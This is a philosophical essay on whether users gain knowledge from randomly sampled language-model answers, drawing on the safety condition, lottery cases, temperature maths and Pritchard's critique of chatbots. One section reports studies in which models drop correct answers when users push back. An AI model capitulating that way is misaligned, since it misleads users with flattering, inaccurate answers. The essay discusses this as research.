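# Can a user know what a language model says when its answers are sampled at random?

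## Sampling, temperature and the safety condition

Large language models usually choose their words by a weighted random draw, so a person who asks the same model the same question twice may get one true answer and one false one. Many philosophers hold that a person knows something only if their belief could not easily have been false. A reader who simply believes a model's true answer would probably also have believed a false one, which another draw might have produced. It is therefore unclear whether the reader knows the answer or was merely lucky.

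The puzzle is about the reader's knowledge. Whether the model knows anything is a separate question. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) find the evidence inconclusive even on whether models have degrees of belief.

### How a model draws its next word

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one, and a higher logit gives a higher probability. The program then picks a token at random according to those probabilities, which Keeling and Street compare to "a weighted lottery". In their example, the input is a question about who directed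 *Fight Club*. The first draw may return "David". The program adds this to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network and draws again, perhaps getting "Fincher". Repeating this loop produces text of any length.

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models pick up causal structure from text, gives the standard formula:

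p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here p_i is the probability of drawing token i, z_i is that token's logit, and T is the temperature, a positive number. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. The sum in the denominator runs over every token j in the vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that, because of this denominator, each token's probability depends on the logits of all the others.

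*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case with a vocabulary of three words. After the text "The dog chased", the logits are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. Halving the temperature doubles every logit and the gaps between them, so "cat" rises to about 0.86 (the paper's own rough figure is 0.90). At T = 2 the gaps halve and "cat" falls to about 0.50. A lower temperature sharpens the distribution, and a higher one flattens it. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so by convention that setting means always taking the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding.

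Developers build chance into language models to improve the writing. According to *Words as Difference Makers*, text is more varied, more interesting and closer to human language when the model does not always take the top token. But very unlikely tokens can lead to nonsense, so some systems exclude them before the draw, for example by top-p truncation.

Users of a model seldom know exactly which distribution they are sampling from. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, ran experiments on three commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but could set the temperature to 1 only where the provider's interface allowed it. The providers also did not disclose all of their other sampling settings.

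### Two worked examples

Often only two candidate answers matter, a true one and a false one. Their odds follow a simple rule. Take tokens a and b and divide the probability of the first by that of the second. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

p_a / p_b = exp(z_a / T) / exp(z_b / T) = exp((z_a − z_b) / T) = (exp(z_a − z_b))^(1/T)

The expression inside the outer brackets, exp(z_a − z_b), equals the odds at T = 1. So the odds at temperature T are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and a temperature of 2 takes their square root. The odds don't depend on the other tokens in the vocabulary, so anyone who has the two probabilities at T = 1 can work out the odds at every other temperature without seeing the logits.

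The first example uses invented numbers. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and each city name is a single token. At T = 1, the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to "Canberra", the right answer, and 0.001 to "Sydney", a common mistake, so the odds are 999 to 1. At T = 0.5, the odds are 999 squared, or about 998,000 to 1. At T = 2, they drop to about 32 to 1, and the model gives the wrong city about three times in a hundred.

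The second example comes from a real model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI was already labelling as legacy when Anj Simmons (2025) tested it in *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground*. Simmons chose a fact for which the internet contains two conflicting figures, the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. A GPS survey in 2016 put it at 1,611 metres, but some government websites went on giving the earlier figure of 1,622. Simmons typed "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" and inspected the probabilities. The model produced "1" and "," as separate tokens, so the token after the comma determined which height it gave. "611" had a probability of 75.29%, "622" had 23.68%, and the next candidate, "613", had 0.13%. According to Simmons, the model learned both heights, each with its own weight, because the training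 text contained both.

If we treat those figures as the probabilities at T = 1 and ignore the other candidates, the odds of the true height against the outdated one are about 3.2 to 1. The table shows the rule applied to both examples.

| Temperature | Odds of Canberra over Sydney | Odds of "611" over "622" | Share of "611" between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 998,000 to 1 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
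| 1 | 999 to 1 | about 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | about 32 to 1 | about 1.8 to 1 | 64% |

The same change of temperature has a much larger effect in one column than in the other. It squares the odds of a right answer, which makes high odds enormous but raises odds of 3 to 1 only to 9 to 1, so the answer is still wrong about one time in ten.

Simmons also tried GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that is now old as well. For the same prompt, it gave "611" a probability of 99.3% and "622" 0.7%. To check whether users would get these answers at those rates, Simmons resampled, running the same prompt 500 times at temperature 1 with a fresh random draw each time. The model answered 1,611 metres in 494 runs and 1,622 in 6, roughly as the probabilities predict. Simmons then added an irrelevant sentence before the prompt, about having $1,622 in a bank account. The probability of the outdated "622" rose to 67.9%,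 and that of "611" fell to 32.1%. The logits in the formula depend on all the text the model has received, so the 99.3% probability applies only to the exact prompt that produced it.

The rule for odds applies to one draw. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities at each step, so it becomes tiny. In Keeling and Street's example, a sequence of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each has a probability of about 0.000014. The content of the passage can still be likely, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. The capital and mountain examples are easier to handle because a single token determines whether the answer is true.

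### Lucky true beliefs

A person can have a true belief and a decent reason for it without having knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives a version of Bertrand Russell's example, in which someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, sees that it shows noon and correctly concludes that it is noon. They do not know that it is noon, because the same glance a few minutes earlier or later would have misled them.

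Most philosophers conclude that knowledge excludes luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* quotes several of them, including Matthias Steup, who called the point "uncontroversial" in 2006. That slightly overstates the agreement, because Stephen Hetherington has since defended the view that knowledge can include luck.

Not every kind of luck prevents knowledge. Duncan Pritchard, one of the main defenders of the safety condition, gives the example of a woman who happens to pass a colleague's door at the one moment when she can overhear a remark inside. The colleague always speaks the truth, and she hears the remark clearly. She is lucky to get the evidence, but given that evidence it is no accident that her belief is true, so she has knowledge. Pritchard argues in *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge* (2013) that a person lacks knowledge when, given how they formed the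 belief, it is a matter of luck that the belief is true. He calls this veritic luck. The distinction matters for language models because a random draw could be lucky for the user in either way.

### The safety condition

Safety is an attempt to say precisely what it takes to avoid veritic luck. In ordinary words, a belief is safe if the person, forming it as they actually did, could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers usually restate this in terms of possible worlds, where a possible world is just a complete way that things could have gone. A close world is one that differs little from the actual course of events, a way things could easily have gone. The condition then reads as follows:

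A person's true belief that p, formed on basis B, is safe if and only if p is true in every close world in which the person believes p on basis B.

The safety condition holds fixed the basis of a belief, which is the method or evidence on which the person forms it. The man with the stopped clock fails the condition because in a close world he looks at the same clock at five to twelve and falsely believes that it is noon. Close worlds in which the person forms no belief do not make a belief unsafe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who sees a car coming down the road might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead, and would then have had no belief about the car. This does not make the belief they did form any less safe. A stricter version, globalised safety, also requires that the person could not easily have formed a false belief with different content on the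 same basis.

The safety condition competes with an older one, sensitivity, which Robert Nozick made popular in 1981. A belief is sensitive when the person would not have held it if it were false. Pritchard objects that sensitivity rules out ordinary knowledge. A woman has seen all day that her colleague's socks do not match, and the colleague has now left for the train. She surely knows that the colleague is still wearing odd socks. But if an armed thief had taken them on the way home, she would still believe this, so her belief is not sensitive. It is safe, though, because such a robbery is a remote possibility.

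The plain wording of safety leaves several things open, including how much error to allow. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa, the other two leading defenders, allow no false belief in any close world, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Pritchard allows none in the closest worlds but allows a few in worlds somewhat further out.

Philosophers also have no agreed measure of how close a possible world is to ours. They judge closeness case by case, and it depends on the person, the belief, the time and the method. A world can be close to ours even if its past is partly different. Suppose Sally sees red shoes in a showroom under red lights. If the owner could easily have put out white shoes that morning, which would have looked the same, then she does not know that the shoes are red, although the world with the white shoes diverged from ours hours before she walked in. Williamson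 says that applying the safety condition already requires some judgements about what people know. If he is right, safety cannot be a neutral test for telling knowledge from lucky belief, but it can still help explain why one case counts as knowledge and another does not.

The basis raises a similar difficulty, since it can be described coarsely or finely. Williamson favours very fine descriptions, so that inferring from a ring that someone is married is one basis when that person reliably wears a ring and another when they do not. The choice matters for language models because "asking a chatbot" covers a vast range of questions and models, including some where error is very likely, whereas "asking this model for the capital of Australia at temperature 0.5" covers a situation in which error hardly ever occurs.

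Finally, safety is only a necessary condition for knowledge. Pritchard imagines someone who forms beliefs about the colour of strangers' socks by tossing a coin, while a helpful demon secretly changes the socks to match. These beliefs could not easily be false, but nobody would call them knowledge, because the believer's abilities play no part in making them true. So if the safety condition is correct, it rules out knowledge for a user whose belief is unsafe, but a user whose belief is safe would still have to meet some further condition.

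### The lottery ticket and the newspaper

Lotteries are the standard test for the safety condition, and they involve chance directly. Pritchard describes a fair lottery in which the odds against any given ticket are a billion to one. After the draw, two women each hold a losing ticket. The first has not heard the result but believes that she has lost, purely because the odds were so long. The second believes this because she has read the winning numbers in a reliable newspaper. Most people judge that only the second woman knows she has lost.

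This is strange if knowledge is a matter of being very probably right. Newspapers take great care over lottery results, but the chance of a misprint is surely higher than one in a billion, so the woman who knows is more likely to be wrong than the person who doesn't.

Safety offers an explanation. Pritchard measures how far away an error is by how much would have to change for it to happen. The first woman would have been wrong if a few coloured balls had fallen slightly differently, with everything else the same. For the second to be wrong, a careful employee would have had to mistype the numbers and several conscientious copyeditors would have had to miss the mistake. The first error is therefore close and the second is remote, whatever their probabilities, so the lottery belief is unsafe and the belief from the newspaper is safe.

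Readers who doubt the verdict about the first woman can consider a variation from *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026), which applies the safety condition to chatbots. A friend tears up your ticket and explains that it was a loser. You then learn that the friend never checked the results and had only thought about the odds. Pritchard suggests that you would be appalled and would say the friend did not know it had lost. This is fairly persuasive, though some of the outrage may come from the risk of losing a large prize, however small the chance that the friend was wrong.

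The same paper distinguishes safety from reliability, which it treats as purely statistical. A method is reliable if a high proportion of its results are true. Believing that a lottery ticket has lost because of the odds is therefore extremely reliable, but still unsafe. Pritchard adds the case of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail on every jump. The percentage would not reassure a skydiver who learned of the flaw. The example assumes that something can come close to failing every time while failing only once in a hundred. That is possible, but it shows how much the argument depends on the idea of closeness once closeness no longer means probability.

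Suppose a user asks the old OpenAI model how high Mount Bartle Frere is, gets "1,611 metres" and believes it. The belief is true, but the user has no reason to hold it other than the model's answer. A different random draw at one token would have been enough to produce "1,622" instead. That seems like the case of the coloured balls. However, the user did not work anything out from the odds, and may never have heard of sampling. They accepted a source's answer about the mountain, much as the second woman accepted her newspaper's report, and in the capital example that source is right 999 times in a thousand.

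## The case that an answer taken on trust is never known

There are two separate reasons to think that this user does not know the height of the mountain. The first is that a language model is the wrong sort of source. Pritchard argues for this in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, and his argument would apply even to a model that involved no chance. The second is that the answer is drawn at random, which Pritchard's paper never mentions. A developer might answer this second argument by removing the randomness.

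### Trust and parachutes

Pritchard argues that a person can appropriately rely on a source only if the source could not easily be wrong, and that a belief counts as knowledge only if the belief could not easily be wrong either. Pritchard adds that generative AI could easily be wrong, although most of what it produces is true, and concludes that a person who believes something purely because a chatbot produced it does not know it, even if it is true.

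This conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It covers only people who have no other basis for their belief, and he accepts that someone can gain knowledge with a chatbot's help if they also have independent support. He also allows that a later system could be a safe and trustworthy source if developers solved the problems he describes, but he doubts that AI agents will do better, because they extend the same technology.

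Pritchard first sets aside the kind of trust that people place in one another, which an informant deserves only if they believe what they tell you. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately because the job requires it. The lessons are true, but a pupil who found out that the teacher didn't believe them would feel betrayed. In Pritchard's view, a language model has no beliefs, so it can't deserve this kind of trust any more than a thermometer can. But people do rely on thermometers, cars and parachutes, so a model might still deserve the trust we give to equipment.

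He argues that equipment deserves trust only if it could not easily fail. The parachute with the design flaw opens 99% of the time, but it does not deserve trust because it nearly fails on every jump. He thinks the same requirement explains why skydivers carry a reserve. Their main parachute is already very likely to open, but with a reserve it could not easily happen that neither opens.

A purely statistical account explains the reserve parachute just as well. If each parachute fails once in a hundred jumps, and the failures are independent, both will fail together about once in ten thousand. A 99% success rate is also far too low for a parachute, which is enough to explain why people would refuse to jump, without appealing to near misses. A fairer test would compare two parachutes that both open 99% of the time, one that nearly fails on every jump and one that opens comfortably except in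 rare freak conditions. Some people would still prefer the second, but perhaps only because the first has a known flaw that makes them doubt its 99% rate will last. The example shows that a device can often come close to failing yet seldom fail. It is less convincing as a reason to care about near misses when the failure rate is the same.

Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, describes a parachute with a design flaw, a weak part that could easily break, and an alarm clock that works 99% of the time but otherwise fails to ring for no apparent reason. Unlike the parachute, nothing suggests that the clock nearly fails on the mornings when it does ring. Calling it unsafe seems to mean only that it sometimes fails and nobody can tell when. If a chatbot is like the parachute, every true answer it gives could easily have been false. This is less obvious if it is like the clock, because then we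 know only that some of its answers go wrong unpredictably.

### Epistemic indifference

The evidence that generative AI could easily be wrong comes from hallucinations, in which a chatbot invents facts and sometimes sources to support them. Human experts also give false information, so Pritchard needs to explain why hallucinations are worse. An expert who makes a mistake is at least trying to convey the truth, and one who lies is conveying something they believe to be false. He thinks hallucinations fit neither description, because the model usually withdraws the claim as soon as the user points out the error. A confused speaker, he reasons, would not concede so readily, and a deceptive one would stick to the story.

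He concludes that hallucinations show what the scholar Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference", meaning that the system fundamentally has no concern for whether its output is true. Its answers are mostly true because it was trained to imitate what knowledgeable people would write. But an imitation can be good without being accurate, so the system also easily produces false answers, and in surprising places. He gives an example from image recognition, where two pictures may look identical to a person, yet a model may describe one correctly and the other absurdly because a few pixels differ.

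*AI and Bullshit* gives a fuller account of this indifference and partly corrects it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined a bullshitter as someone who does not care whether what they say is true. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, a bullshitter says whatever will impress or persuade. A listener should not rely on a bullshitter, even one who says mostly true things, because they would have said something false if that had served them better. Pritchard thinks that AI, like a bullshitter, is an unsafe source, but he denies that it is a bullshitter. Bullshitters have motives, among which truth ranks low, but AI has no motives and so "doesn't even rise to the level of indifference". Its problem is that it lacks contact with the world, since people form their beliefs in response to their surroundings, while a model learns only from what people have already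 said about them.

This correction is plausible, but it weakens the argument. A bullshitter's true statements could easily have been false because some other motive might have favoured a falsehood. If a model has no motives, that reason does not apply to it. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, and its readings are still safe because they depend on the temperature. A model lacks a thermometer's direct contact with what it reports, but so does a printed encyclopaedia, which contains only what people have written about the world, and readers learn a great deal from one. The absence of concern for truth therefore cannot show by itself that a model's true answers could easily have been false, so the case has to rest on how models behave.

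Models may also differ from one another here. Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, concluded that large language models can bullshit but need not, depending on how developers build them.

### Does readiness to retract show indifference?

Models admit their errors less readily than much of the argument assumes. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models could take back their own wrong answers as they continued writing, but seldom did. The researchers also measured a signal inside the networks of whether the model treated its answer as correct, which they call its belief. Models tended not to retract a wrong answer when this signal marked it as correct, and changing the signal changed how often they retracted. Pritchard would object to the word "belief", but whatever the signal is called, some hallucinations look more like an expert's mistake than he allows, because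 the system has registered the false answer as true.

He has in mind a user who objects, and that experiment did not include one. Models often back down when users object, even when their answer was right. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. After pushback, they abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, respectively. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushback led them to the right one in only 12.5% and 14.0%. They were not responding to evidence. The Qwen model backed down more often after a bare "Are you sure?" than after a claim of authority, and the Llama model did so most often after emotional appeals.

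Larger models do this too. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven frontier models questions from a standard multiple-choice exam, then challenged their correct answers with a written argument for another option. The models' rates of changing their answers ranged from 17.5% to 97.3%.

If a model would also have apologised for a true answer, its apology is poor evidence about how it came to give a false one. A more ordinary explanation for the apologies is that models tend to agree with users. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier research that traced this habit partly to human preference judgements, which reward agreement. A person with the same habit might give an honest answer and then back down at the first sign of disagreement. We would call that person spineless, but we would not conclude that they had never cared whether their first answer was true.

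Some models give up a true answer for no reason when pressed, and a defender of the argument could fairly reply that this shows indifference to truth. But the reply concerns the model's second answer, and the user in Pritchard's argument trusts the first one without ever objecting to it.

The habit also varies. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 controlled replays on eleven frontier models, comparing each model's response to a user's objection with its response when they deleted the objection. On questions that have a true answer, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), even a single model can either cave in or correct itself after an objection, depending on how long a reply it is allowed to write. This may be why *Not One Belief*,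 which studied short factual answers, found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones.

A model that re-derives its answer and finds the error does roughly what a careful expert would do. Its readiness to retract is therefore weak evidence that all generative AI is indifferent to the truth, though it is a good reason not to treat a model's apology as proof that its first answer was false.

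### Average error and easy questions

Even if hallucinations show that generative AI in general errs easily, the user wants to know about one particular answer.

Suppose a model is asked a thousand questions. Nine hundred are easy, and it gets each of these wrong once in a thousand times. The other hundred are obscure, and it gets each of these wrong half the time. On average it will give about 51 false answers, an error rate of 5%, and 50 of them will be to the obscure questions. Someone who asks an easy question has a one in a thousand chance of getting a false answer, so the 5% rate gives them almost no information about how close they came to a false belief. Real models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) found that models gave more consistent birth dates for famous people than for obscure ones.

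Pritchard's own example of a good source depends on a similar distinction. He trusts the newspaper's lottery results because it takes care over them. He does not consider the error rate for everything newspapers print, which would be much higher. If it is fair to judge a newspaper by its lottery results, it seems fair to judge a model by its answers about capital cities.

He could reply that the newspaper's care follows a known pattern, whereas a model's errors occur where nobody expects them. The pixel example suggests this, as does the irrelevant sentence about a bank account that made a model favour the wrong height for Mount Bartle Frere. However, the internet contained two conflicting figures for that mountain, so the question was not an easy one. The reply would need evidence that trivial changes also produce false answers to questions on which the sources agree.

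He could also object that a trusting user cannot tell which questions are easy. That is often true, and it is a good reason for caution. But safety depends on how easily the user could have been wrong, and a user can be safe from error without being able to tell. The objection is stronger against a user who would believe a chatbot about anything. If they believe an answer just because the chatbot said so, and they could easily have asked it something obscure, then they could easily have formed a false belief on the same basis. Under globalised safety, this would count against them even if the question they did ask was easy.

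So the argument from indifference is more persuasive against indiscriminate trust than against trusting a particular answer to an easy question. It gives good grounds for saying that chatbots as a class should not be believed on every subject, but it does not show that every true belief taken from one could easily have been false.

### The argument from the random draw

Sampling offers a way to reach that stronger conclusion without any claim about indifference. The argument runs as follows:

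1. The model drew its answer at random from several possible answers.
2. At least one false answer had a probability above zero.
3. A world in which the draw produces that false answer, with everything before the draw unchanged, is a close world.
4. In that world the user believes the false answer, on the same basis as they actually believe the true one.
5. So the user could easily have formed a false belief on that basis, and their actual belief is unsafe.

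If knowledge requires safety, the user does not know the answer.

The argument applies whatever the source is like. For example, a librarian might always look up the right answer, then roll three dice and read out a wrong one if all three came up six. This librarian knows the truth and gives a wrong answer only once in 216 times on average, but the five steps still apply to anyone who takes the librarian's word for it. They would also apply to any future AI that chose its answers by a random draw, however much its developers had done to connect it with the world.

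Jacomy and Borra come close to this argument. They hold that when a model answers inconsistently, its correct answers are epistemic luck rather than knowledge. But they are asking about the model's knowledge, not the user's. They also set the temperature at or near zero and produced the inconsistency by rewording the question.

The first premise holds for most ordinary use, though chance may enter earlier than the examples so far suggest. Foster explains that a model with its reasoning mode switched on generates many tokens of reasoning before it answers. A different draw at any of those tokens could change the reasoning, and with it the answer, before the model reaches the word that names a city or a height.

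*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper on a different question, supports the second premise. It points out that at any temperature above zero, a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question on different occasions. Softmax gives every token some probability, so unless something else intervenes, a model has some chance of answering any question falsely, even what two and two make. The argument would then imply that a user never gains knowledge from a sampled answer by simply trusting it.

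Truncation can make the premise false. Top-p truncation keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen level p, and discards the rest. If p is 0.95, "Canberra", with a probability of 0.999, reaches the level alone, so "Sydney" cannot be sampled. Both heights of Mount Bartle Frere remain possible, because "611" has a probability of only about 0.75. The argument therefore rules out knowledge of the capital only when truncation is off. But truncation removes an error that would have occurred just once in a thousand times, and most users never see the setting. It would be odd if a user's knowledge of the capital of Australia depended on it.

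The argument depends most on the third premise, which treats sampling an answer like drawing the coloured balls in the lottery. The premise applies however improbable the false answer was, as long as its probability was not zero.

The fourth is true of only some users. Someone who has never heard of Mount Bartle Frere would have believed 1,622 metres as readily as 1,611. But nobody would believe that the capital of Australia is a banana, and a user who already knew that it isn't Sydney would have rejected "Sydney". A false answer can make a user's belief unsafe only if the user would have accepted it.

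The last step requires globalised safety, because the false belief in the close world has a different content from the true belief in this one. Philosophers have good reason to extend the safety condition to beliefs with other contents. Someone who correctly guesses the answer to a sum has a belief that could not have been false, since arithmetic does not vary between worlds, but they were still lucky, because they might easily have guessed another number. However, anyone who extends the condition has to say which other beliefs count, and Zhao argues in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that none of the existing proposals succeeds. Zhao finds that they give the wrong verdict on both a case of lucky true belief and a case of knowledge.

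## The case that a sampled answer can be known

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) imagines asking Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for the capital of Burkina Faso and getting the answer "Ouagadougou". He finds it obvious that he has gained knowledge, at least in some sense, and rejects any account of chatbots that makes this impossible. If he is right and the same holds for language models, an argument that nobody ever knows a sampled answer on trust must have a false premise.

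Mallory points out that many chatbots look up their answers in a database or use replies that a programmer wrote by hand, and a lookup involves no random draw. So anyone who defends sampled answers still has to explain how a user could learn from a source that might have answered differently a moment later. They can compare the model to a more familiar source of knowledge, or deny that knowledge requires safety.

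### Models as measuring instruments

People learn the temperature from thermometers even though thermometers have no knowledge. According to Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, the philosopher Ernest Sosa set two conditions for learning from an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation where the person uses it, and the person must have a non-arbitrary reason to assume that it is, such as having seen it give good results many times or having heard from others that it works.

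Neither requirement includes understanding. Mallory gives the example of a pocket calculator, which has no intentions and no grasp of numerals. Someone who types in a sum can still learn the answer, because the calculator's outputs correspond reliably and systematically to those of the mathematical function. He thinks people treat both calculators and language models as speakers in a game of make-believe, and can learn about the real world by playing it. But he offers no general theory of when to trust a chatbot, because he thinks that depends on how its developers built and trained it.

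A model that samples is more like a stochastic measuring device, whose output depends partly on chance, than a calculator, which gives the same result every time. Mallory suggests this comparison in the title of a later chapter, *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices*, in *Communicating with AI* (2026), edited by Herman Cappelen and Rachel Sterken. Scientists already learn from such devices. Radioactive atoms decay at random moments, so a Geiger counter next to a steady source might register 10,050 clicks in one minute and 9,930 in the next. The typical variation is about the square root of the expected count, which for 10,000 clicks is 100, or 1%. Someone who reads 10,050 and concludes that the source produces about 10,000 clicks a minute can know this, even though the exact reading depended on chance.

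Some sampled answers can be known if the user draws only an approximate conclusion from them. Iizuka makes a similar point in reply to Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who argue that no instrument is reliable because none is perfectly accurate. He says a person who glances at a clock usually concludes only that it is about five to two, which is true even if the clock is slightly off. When asked the height of Mount Bartle Frere, the old OpenAI model gave a combined probability of 99.1% to 1,611, 1,622 and 1,613 metres. A user who concluded only that the mountain is about 1,600 metres high would have been right on almost any draw. This doesn't help a user who needs the exact height, or one who wants the name of a capital city, which can't be approximated.

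It is also unclear what a language model measures. One question in the publisher's description of *Communicating with AI* is whether AI systems are "instruments that measure and model language". If they are, "1,622 metres" was not a faulty reading, because some government websites gave that height. The user's mistake would be to infer the mountain's height from what people have written about it. That kind of inference is safe for the capital of Australia, which the great majority of sources get right, but risky for a mountain whose height is given differently by different sources.

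Iizuka raises a more serious difficulty. The position of a clock's hands is neither true nor false until someone interprets it, so he argues that an instrument needs stability, a constant relation between its output and the world. You can learn the time from a clock that always runs ten minutes fast, if you know about the ten minutes, but not from one that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. A model that gives two different heights for one mountain, at odds of about three to one, looks rather like the erratic clock. A model that answers "Canberra" 999 times in a thousand is much more stable, though not perfectly so.

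Whether that is stable enough depends on what Sosa's first requirement means. Iizuka uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to produce truths, and notes that Sosa uses it to mean safety. If Sosa's meaning is right, calling the model an instrument does not answer the argument from the random draw, which is that the model's answer could easily have been false. If a tendency to produce truths is enough, the answer about Canberra meets the requirement, but only because the instrument view has dropped the safety condition.

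The requirement of a non-arbitrary reason is easier to meet. A thermometer's maker can explain why mercury expands with heat, but no such explanation supports a model's answer about a capital city. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, writes that these newer instruments learn from data how to turn an input into a measurement, instead of relying on a fixed function with a physical basis. Their users must rely mostly on experience. Someone who has checked a model's answers about capitals many times has that experience, but a first-time user may know only the chatbot's reputation.

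### Sources that do not know

A model may be more like a speaker than a thermometer. If so, it is a speaker with no knowledge of its own, and some philosophers think that nobody can gain knowledge by taking such a speaker's word. They rely on a counter-closure principle for testimony: roughly, if a hearer knows something purely because a source told them, then the source knew it too. On this principle, if models know nothing, users can gain no knowledge by trusting them, whether or not their answers are sampled at random. Baggio (2025) examines such principles in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* and asks whether AI systems could generate knowledge or understanding that they do not possess.

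Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher is a counterexample to the principle that people can gain knowledge from testimony only if the speaker has that knowledge. The teacher tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She does not believe this, so she does not know it, yet Lackey holds that pupils who accept it come to know it. As Iizuka reports Lackey's view, the testimony must be reliable, but the person giving it need not have knowledge. Lackey does not count machines as testifiers, so applying her example to chatbots goes further than she does.

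A defender of counter-closure could reply that somebody in the chain knows. Biologists worked out the history of our species and wrote the textbooks, and the teacher passes on what they found. But this reply also helps the chatbot's user, because people who knew the capital of Australia wrote much of the text the model trained on. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends the idea that even novel text from a model can have content that depends on the human originals.

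Even people who think a model's words are meaningless can accept that a sampled answer can be known. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues that a model's sentences mean nothing, because the model has no intentions that could give them a meaning, but allows that readers gain knowledge by supplying a meaning themselves. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the model answers that a bat can. They assume that "bat" refers to the animal, since an answer about sports equipment would be irrelevant, and so learn something true. The paper leaves open what kind of knowledge this is if it does not come from testimony.

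The teacher shows that a source can lack belief and still pass on knowledge. But her lesson does not depend on chance, since the curriculum requires it and she would give it in any close world. Suppose she instead shuffles four cards, three with the current height of Mount Bartle Frere and one with the outdated figure, and reads out whichever she draws. A pupil hears "1,611 metres" and believes it. The figure came from surveyors who knew the height, but it would be strange to say that the pupil knows it. It would make no difference if the teacher sincerely believed whatever card she drew.

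If only one card in a thousand is wrong, it is much harder to say what the pupil knows. The capital example has the same odds, and Lackey's case doesn't help us judge them.

### The atomic clock

A bolder defence is to accept that the user's belief is unsafe but deny that knowledge requires safety. It relies on examples in which someone seems to know something even though they could easily have been wrong.

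In *Knowledge Under Threat* (2014), the philosopher Tomas Bogardus describes the world's most accurate clock, which hangs in an office and keeps time with a very sensitive radiation sensor. Someone has left a small amount of a radioactive isotope nearby. It could decay at any moment, and when it does it will disrupt the sensor and freeze the clock at 8:22. Against the odds, it has not decayed yet when someone looks at the working clock at 8:22 and correctly believes that it is 8:22. Bogardus thinks this person knows the time. But the isotope could easily have decayed already, and if the person had then looked at 8:25, they would have believed it was 8:22. The belief therefore seems unsafe.

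Juan Comesaña's *Unsafe Knowledge* (2005) gives an example about testimony. Andy is giving a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has asked Judy to stand at a crossroads and send guests down the left-hand road. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right-hand road. Another guest seriously considers dressing as Michael but decides against it. Judy tells this guest that the party is down the left-hand road, and it is. Comesaña holds that the guest knows where the party is, although the same directions would have been false if the guest had dressed as Michael.

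Safety theorists can reply in two ways. They can deny that these people have knowledge. Someone who heard about the isotope afterwards might well feel lucky that the clock was still running, and might then hesitate to say that the person who looked at it knew the time. Or they can argue that the beliefs are safe after all. Fernando Broncano-Berrocal argues in *Is Safety in Danger?* (2014) that Bogardus's case only confirms that the safety condition must hold fixed the method a person uses to form a belief, and that the method depends partly on facts outside the person's head. Reading a working clock is then a different method from reading a frozen one. This excludes worlds in which the isotope has decayed, and in the remaining worlds the belief is true. A similar reply to Comesaña would treat Judy's ordinary directions and her directions to Michael as different sources.

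The clock resembles a sampled answer in that both usually give the right result, and in both cases a random event could have produced a wrong one but did not. The risk of error was greater with the clock, because the isotope would probably have decayed by 8:22, whereas the chance of "Sydney" was one in a thousand. If the person in the office has knowledge despite such a large risk, it is hard to see why a much smaller one should prevent the user from having it.

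But chance plays a different role in the two cases. The isotope is a threat from outside the clock, and while it remains intact, chance doesn't affect how the clock arrives at its reading. A model that samples produces every answer by a random draw, including the right ones. This makes Broncano-Berrocal's reply hard to apply to the model. Unlike a frozen clock, a model that draws "Sydney" is working as its developers intended, so "using a working model" covers the bad draws as well as the good ones. Someone defending the user's claim to know could define the basis as "using the model when it draws the right answer", but then any lucky guess would count as safe.

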